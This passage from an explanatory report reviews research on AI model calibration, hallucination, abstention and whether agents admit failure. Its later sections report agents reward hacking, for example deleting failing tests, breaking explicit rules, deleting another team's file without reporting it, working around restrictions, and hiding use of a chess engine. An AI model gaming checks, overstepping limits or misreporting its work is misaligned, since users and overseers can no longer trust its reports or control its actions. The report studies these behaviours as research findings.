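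Other experiments found similar results. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the same data with different methods. Training it to imitate correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, whereas preference training and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), rewarding an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct mathematical answers raised its average confidence from about 88% to more than 98%. Its accuracy also rose, but a measure of its overconfidence on competition problems increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

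*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that such training can also damage discrimination, a model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The paper changes the training method to correct this, and reports better calibration on six benchmarks without a loss of accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) rewards a model for stating accurate confidence both before and after it reasons. Further training therefore doesn't have to make models overconfident if the reward takes confidence into account. It is unclear to what extent the companies behind the leading models do this.

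### Obscure facts

Instructions can also improve stated confidence without new training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly little-known people, places and works. The model got slightly more than half of the questions wrong. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.17 and a Brier score of 0.218. If it had always stated its overall success rate as its confidence, its Brier score would have been about 0.25, so its stated confidence was only modestly informative.

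The researchers then told the model that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose one, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. They added five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The ECE fell to 0.10 and the Brier score to 0.186. However, the model did not get better at choosing which questions to answer. With the new prompt, 35.5% of the answers it gave were wrong. If the researchers had instead kept the same number of answers from the old prompt, picking those with the highest stated confidence, 32.3% would have been wrong. The new prompt did help the two other models in the study choose better which questions to answer.

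### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is a good test of confidence because models can't have memorised answers that nobody knows yet. The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the rest are generated automatically from databases, such as records of share prices. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports that, when the benchmark began, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model on a sample of 200 questions.

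Models soon overtook the general public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, are harder to beat. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters scored about 0.085. The institute expected models to match them in November 2026.

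In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

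*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, disputes the comparison because the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute acknowledged that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters on market questions see the current market price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. None of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat that price, and 442 scored worse than it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Two forecasters who stay near the market price will get similar scores, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence that they are equally good at judging events for themselves.

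A separate tournament has people and AI systems forecast at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots were behind by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026, and the summer gap could easily be chance. The best people still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

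These two sets of results are strong evidence that the best AI systems are now close to top human forecasters on ordinary yes-or-no questions. Less is known about other kinds of forecast. The open problems listed in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) include conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander also estimates that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

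A good forecasting score also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's "95% sure" is reliable. The specialised systems search for evidence and often average several forecasts, which tends to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle. The Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination, so the forecaster with the best score may not be the best calibrated. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a model with different scoring rules as the reward. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and discrimination, but one trained on a logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

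### How people read a model's confidence

Most users never see a model's probabilities and judge an answer by how it reads. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this works. Participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. They were also worse than the model's token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones.

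Longer explanations made participants more confident in answers that were no more accurate. People may take length as a sign of knowledge because a person who doesn't know a subject usually has little to say about it, which isn't true of a language model.

The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence. For example, an answer with a low token probability came with a phrase such as "I am not sure". This brought people's estimates closer to the model's real accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Expressing uncertainty in words can therefore close much of the gap between estimated and real accuracy, at least for the older models in these experiments.

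But the researchers chose the wording using token probabilities, whereas a chatbot normally generates its own. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, the phrases that models generated were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If "I'm not sure" appears almost as often with right answers as with wrong ones, readers who take it seriously will doubt many good answers and still accept many bad ones. Companies could avoid this by choosing the wording from adjusted token probabilities, which they can access even when their users can't.

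## Why do models guess when they do not know?

A model that is unsure of a fact often makes something up instead of saying so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and they can be costly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a $5,000 fine for lawyers who submitted legal research with invented cases.

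Kalai and colleagues, who mostly work at OpenAI, argue that learning to predict text makes some errors almost unavoidable. Later training could remove them, they say, but most tests give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, so developers have little incentive to train it to do so.

### Why true training text still produces errors

Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to match text would make errors even if every sentence it learned from were true.

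Nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for these people too. It won't reliably say "I don't know", because writers say that when they lack the information themselves, regardless of what is in the model's training text. There are 365 possible dates, so nearly all of the model's guesses will be wrong.

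The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same reasoning explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data.

This is a special case of a more general result, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone shows the model a mixture of true and false statements, half of each, and counts a statement as "accepted" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then:

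error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of acceptable answers to a question and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is small for a model that has only learned to predict text. If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it misjudges half the statements, so by the formula nearly everything it writes about birthdays will be wrong.

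Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. It doesn't explain every common hallucination. For example, models often invent books and articles, although real titles tend to appear in many places. The researchers suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database. The theory also doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would match ordinary text very badly, but a company can train a chatbot to do something other than match text.

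### When a guess is worth making

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than declining to answer whenever a model has any chance of being right, even 1%. With a 30% chance, a guess earns an average of 0.3 points.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a test tells the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold t, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess is worth on average:

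p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the penalty makes the instruction worth following. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, the results are:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

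Few influential tests work like this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair one with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers.

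| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

The older o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini only because it guessed more often. When researchers told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### Measuring how often models guess

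AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, takes guessing into account. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One question asks for the energy content of a coal product to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly right. The model can't search the web, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident.

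The test reports three measures. Let c be the number of right answers, p the partly right ones, i the wrong ones and a the questions the model declined:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it differs from the share of all questions the model gets wrong.

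Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first on two of the measures, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between them means that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

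About 87% of the model's clearly right or wrong answers were right, so the 57% hallucination rate does not mean that it is wrong more than half the time. A far less useful model, which knew only 40% of the answers and guessed wrongly on a fifth of the rest, would also be wrong on 12% of questions, but its hallucination rate would be only 20%.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even if it judges its own knowledge well. Suppose a model is correctly 60% sure of each of 100 answers, and it gains one point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer. It should answer every question, since getting 60 right and 40 wrong would give it a net score of 20, compared with zero for declining them all. But its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never declined.

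A low rate can mislead too. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. When the test began in 2025, such a model would have come fourth out of 36 on net score, because only three models scored above zero. The best net score then was 4.8, so the leading models have improved a great deal, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

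The strongest models still differ greatly in how often they guess. GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate, which means GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is at most 79% and it must have answered at least about 12% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort must have answered at most about 4% wrongly, whatever its accuracy. But Claude Fable 5.2 at different settings takes the top three places, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is at most 64 and it must have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. The comparison doesn't isolate the models themselves, because their effort settings also differ.

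Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer loses one point, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher. If each lost nine points, it would score about −29, which is worse than not answering at all, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score above zero even if it got only 30% of the questions right.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Guessing provably raises accuracy, but it is harder to show that commercial models guess for this reason, because companies publish little about how they train their models and choose which versions to release.

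Models may guess for two reasons. Training that rewards only right answers gives no credit for "I don't know", so it favours any guess that might be right. Companies may also reject a more cautious version of a model because it does worse on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues (2026) show how this could happen with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers a question twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree.

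With this check, GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably prefer the safer version, but it scores seven points lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The same happened with Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers stated a penalty of one point in the prompt and scored the models accordingly, all four did better with the check.

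The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful improvement, but it does not show how often companies have rejected such an improvement for this reason. Scoring seems to be only part of the explanation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same tests, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, so companies evidently have considerable freedom to train models that guess less.

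Changing the tests has drawbacks. Users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test that always does so is unlike ordinary use. No single penalty suits every question. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for usually does little harm, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry might be dangerous. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also leaves out useful replies in between, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues raise these problems but still favour stating the penalty, because a model can then guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't.

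### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The proposal works only if models adjust to the penalty they are given. In the 2026 experiment, the four leading models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But without the extra check, all of them scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%. This means that the share of their answers that were right was below the threshold, so they were too confident to follow the instruction well.

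Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon told the models to decline a question if their chance of being right was below the threshold, and told them that declining would earn a fraction of a point equal to the threshold. In some tests, Moon also told them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions the models declined.

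| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a huge effect, but the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models declined slightly less often at a 90% threshold than at 50%. An evaluation that reported only the 91% would make these models look very careful, although they would have declined just as often at a much lower threshold.

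Declining over 90% of the time at every threshold would be correct if the models thought they had less than a 50% chance of being right on nearly every question. That could explain the second row of the table but not all of the behaviour behind the first. Without the extra line, models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no fixed level of confidence can justify. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one model.

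Moon also gave models one of their own answers and told them how likely it was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04, or 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and the answer. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, reached 0.46 with the question and answer included. But being able to compare the two numbers was evidently not enough when it had to estimate its own chance of being right, since raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of questions it declined to answer by only about three percentage points.

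A simple program can compare the model's confidence with the threshold instead. Moon had each model estimate how likely its answer was to be true, corrected those estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers that scored above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. The program's advantage largely disappeared at higher thresholds. It also depended on using suitable questions for the correction. When Moon corrected the estimates with general trivia and then asked about more obscure facts, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than declining every question would have.

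These results are strong evidence that a model can often decline to answer without weighing the risk. They are weaker evidence of how well today's leading models weigh it, because the largest model Moon tested had 32 billion parameters, and the leading models in the 2026 experiment did respond to the threshold.

### What prompts and training can change

Since wording matters so much, a good prompt might be enough to make a model decline the questions it would get wrong. The table compares GPT-5 mini's results on the same questions about little-known facts under simpler prompts and under Zong and colleagues' full prompt, which combines stated confidence, points and principles. For the last column, the researchers made the model guess on every question it had declined.

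| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| Full prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |

The simple instruction cut wrong answers the most, but the model also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B withheld even more and answered only 0.2% of the questions. Asking for confidence helped prevent this excessive withholding. Without that part of the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of questions.

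However, the model didn't use the stated points to calculate when to answer. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", answering was worthwhile only above a 70% chance of being right. In a version without the principles, 41.8% of the model's answers were wrong. Zong and colleagues then raised the penalty from one point to 100, so that answering was worthwhile only above a 99.4% chance of being right, but 42.5% of the model's answers were still wrong. When they raised the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points, the share of wrong answers fell to 28.5%. The model still answered some questions, even though a correct answer earned only one point.

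Training can change behaviour more deeply, but a model may learn a narrower rule than its developers intended. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer if its estimated chance of being right met a given threshold, either 50% or 90%, and to decline otherwise. At the 50% threshold, the trained model answered 31% of questions. At 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, it should have answered more but answered only 17%. Training with four thresholds largely fixed this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

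The learned caution was also fragile. After the first kind of training, the model answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When Moon also asked for a reply of only a few words, it answered more than 93%. The second kind of training didn't fix this. But Moon tried only one training method, mainly on one small model, and cites work in which models trained for a single fixed penalty did better. The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini also suggests that large developers can make a model decline much more often, though both models still answered nearly everything when the prompt told them to guess.

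### Guessing in longer conversations

Short factual questions are easy to grade, but people also use models for research that takes several exchanges. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. It counts a claim as a hallucination if its reference fails or doesn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models when the test came out, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it.

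Searching the web therefore roughly halved the problem. A model can still misread a page it finds, or find nothing useful and answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when a search fails. Conversations add another risk, because an invented reference in one reply becomes part of the text the model uses to write the next. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard and Anthropic has since replaced the model, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often a current chatbot makes things up in everyday use.

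*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looks at more ordinary questions. The charity's staff put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then checked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand, covering topics from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes gave an outdated figure or policy as if it were current, and several described rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The sample is too small to show how common such failures are, and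 the daily changes could have several causes, including random sampling, different search results and updates to the chatbots.

Asking a chatbot the same question again can reveal answers that change, but a chatbot that relies on an old figure may repeat it every time. For a benefit rate or a voting rule, the user needs to check the source's date and which part of the country it covers.

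## Do models admit that a task is beyond them or has failed?

An agent that takes on a task it can't do may work for hours and hand over something that only looks finished. It could instead decline the task, point out that the request makes no sense, or report that it failed. Models from 2024 and 2025 often did none of these. In tests of newer agents published in December 2026, the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete the task ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

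### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The models then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off written reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate.

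Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still gave higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't, so the estimates were somewhat informative. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

A second experiment penalized overconfidence. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model gained $1 for each contract it completed, lost $1 for each it accepted but failed, and could decline any of them. It should therefore have accepted only contracts it had more than a 50% chance of completing.

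The researchers chose contracts that the model had a 50% chance of completing. Accepting all nine would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that accepted only the ones it could complete would earn about $4.50. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts, so it had a chance to learn from them.

GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more selective without getting better at predicting which tasks it could do. Being selective helps any model whose estimates are at least slightly informative. For example, a model that accepts the half it rates itself most likely to complete, and succeeds on 65% of those, would earn about $1.35 over nine contracts. The models that learned from failure still predicted that they would succeed more than half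 the time.

### Losing track of failure during a task

An agent that starts a task too confidently could still stop when the task goes badly. To test this, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 larger programming problems, allowed up to 70 tool calls on each, and asked for a new estimate after every call. This time some of the models could reason in writing.

Most of the estimates didn't improve, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would eventually solve and more slowly on those they would fail. The estimates were therefore most informative early on, and later became less informative than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

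Several Sonnet models judged their work more accurately when asked to reflect on it after submitting it, though they were still overconfident. Someone using an agent could therefore ask it for a separate review at the end.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both about a year old, and the study did not test people for comparison. People also underestimate how long a job will take or how hard it will be, so the overconfidence may not be unique to models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of what models know about themselves, cites another study in which models that reasoned better were not better at assessing themselves, even on simple reading tasks.

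*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested self-knowledge by asking models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, along with the correct answer. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions that they clearly could answer. A model could meet the request by, for example, multiplying two large prime numbers step by step and then asking for the factors of the result, which are much harder to find.

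### Questions that have no answer

Some requests are impossible for anyone to fulfill. Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog without saying what it weighs. The only good reply is to ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose.

This example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, who combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. They cover six situations:

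- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background information leaves out a necessary detail
- it is unclear what the user is asking for

A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing detail or pointed out the problem. Another model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

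Models' success at declining questions they should not answer ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. They rarely declined questions they should have answered, so the main problem was answering too often. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well, although larger models usually know more facts.

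Training models to reason made them worse at recognising questions they can't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions recognised unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They did worse even on maths problems that the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting necessary information. The models often invented the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

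Letting one of these models reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made its answers to ordinary questions more accurate, but did not help it recognise unanswerable ones and sometimes made it worse at doing so. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, so the effect may not be general. A system prompt that described when not to answer helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

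These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In one test from around the same time, o1-preview produced full plans for more than half of the impossible block-stacking problems. There have been signs of improvement since then. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to prove false theorems, it never claimed to have succeeded. But recognising a false theorem during a long proof attempt is different from noticing that a pet owner left out a weight.

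### What counts as cheating

An agent that can't complete a task may make it look complete. *ImpossibleBench* gives the example of a coding agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug they detect. Researchers call this reward hacking because the agent gets the reward without doing the work.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using,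 then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The score measures cheating, which is not quite the same as false reporting. An agent that fails honestly and says so doesn't count as cheating. The score presumably does count an agent that cheats and then explains exactly what it did, although that explanation leaves the user much better off than silence would.

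### How far do 25 scenarios generalise?

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A score of 4% could mean that a model always cheats in one scenario or occasionally in all of them. Repeating the same scenarios more often wouldn't show how it behaves in other situations. Even if a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from some kind of work, it could still cheat in up to about 11% of such scenarios (1 − 0.05^(1/25), at 95% confidence). Gray Swan's scenarios aren't a random sample, because its researchers wrote them and the scenarios share 11 environments. Keeping them private at least prevents developers from training on them.

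Models may also cheat more on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on tasks that are too hard for it.

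Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with more than 20,000 agents across six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's successful cheat. On new problems, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions.

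Cybersecurity tests give a less favourable picture of some low-scoring developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted an agent as cheating if it left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested did this at least some of the time, and most would not admit it when asked. In a later simulation, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI had turned off some of the model's safeguards. But they are a reason not to treat 0.8% as a general rate of misconduct.

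### Working around a restriction

Agents also overstep outside tests designed to catch them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways its developers had not intended. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

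Users often want agents to persist. An agent that gave up at the first error message would never have finished the Bun rewrite. But it can be difficult to tell an obstacle from a deliberate limit, such as a fee for access to data. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases, though it adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

The report describes examples but gives no overall rate. Such behaviour may be rare in everyday use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. But a long task can involve hundreds of responses, so the share of affected tasks could be much higher.

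### Does the model know that it has failed?

A model might report success because it hasn't detected its failure. It might also detect the failure but report success anyway, because its training rewarded work that looked successful. Better feedback would help with the first problem, but the second needs a change in what training rewards.

The contract experiment helps to separate real overconfidence from a learned habit of sounding sure, because models lost money when they accepted a contract and failed. A model that expected to fail but had learned to sound sure should have stated a high chance of success and then declined the contract. Barkan and colleagues found instead that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances they stated, so most of the overconfidence seems to have been real. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be an exception, because it began declining many more contracts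 while its stated confidence fell only a little. The researchers attribute this to caution about losses, but it would also happen if the model had become less confident than it said.

In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra presented runs that had failed because of its own token limit as a finding about other models. This also looks like an undetected error, since nothing suggests that the model had identified the cause of the failures.

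Much of the cheating is harder to explain this way. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, four models given an impossible sorting task often cheated even when the prompt prohibited it, and they often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failing.

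*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* provides better evidence, because it doesn't depend only on what models write about themselves. It put GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in games against a computer opponent and varied how good their honest options were. The models cheated less when they had a workable alternative. A model that didn't know it was losing would have had no reason to respond to that difference.

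Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models given unanswerable questions often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could internally recognise that a problem had no solution without saying so. This suggests that the models had the information but did not act on it. But some of the doubt in their working may be habit, because one of the models had learned to question itself constantly, even on answerable questions.

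Training probably contributes. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of training. The early stages made the model better at recognising most kinds of unanswerable question, but training on answers that a program can check made it worse. Rewarding only right answers could make a model less willing to admit a problem or worse at noticing one, and the result doesn't show which happened.

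Some apparent cheating may come from how a model interprets its instructions, rather than from ignorance or concealment. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess against a strong program in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine it found on the computer in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final replies. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it played all five new games without the engine and lost. The model may have originally thought that tools counted as part of its ability. Even so, a user reading its original replies would have believed that it could beat one of the world's best chess programs unaided.

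Unclear rules can't explain why models broke explicit ones. Together, the experiments suggest that models often fail to predict that a task is beyond them, but that when they cheat, they usually have enough information to report it honestly.

Developers can make cheating harder without waiting for better training. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced the rate of cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks that models completed. Catching a cheat afterwards is less effective when agents share their work. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.
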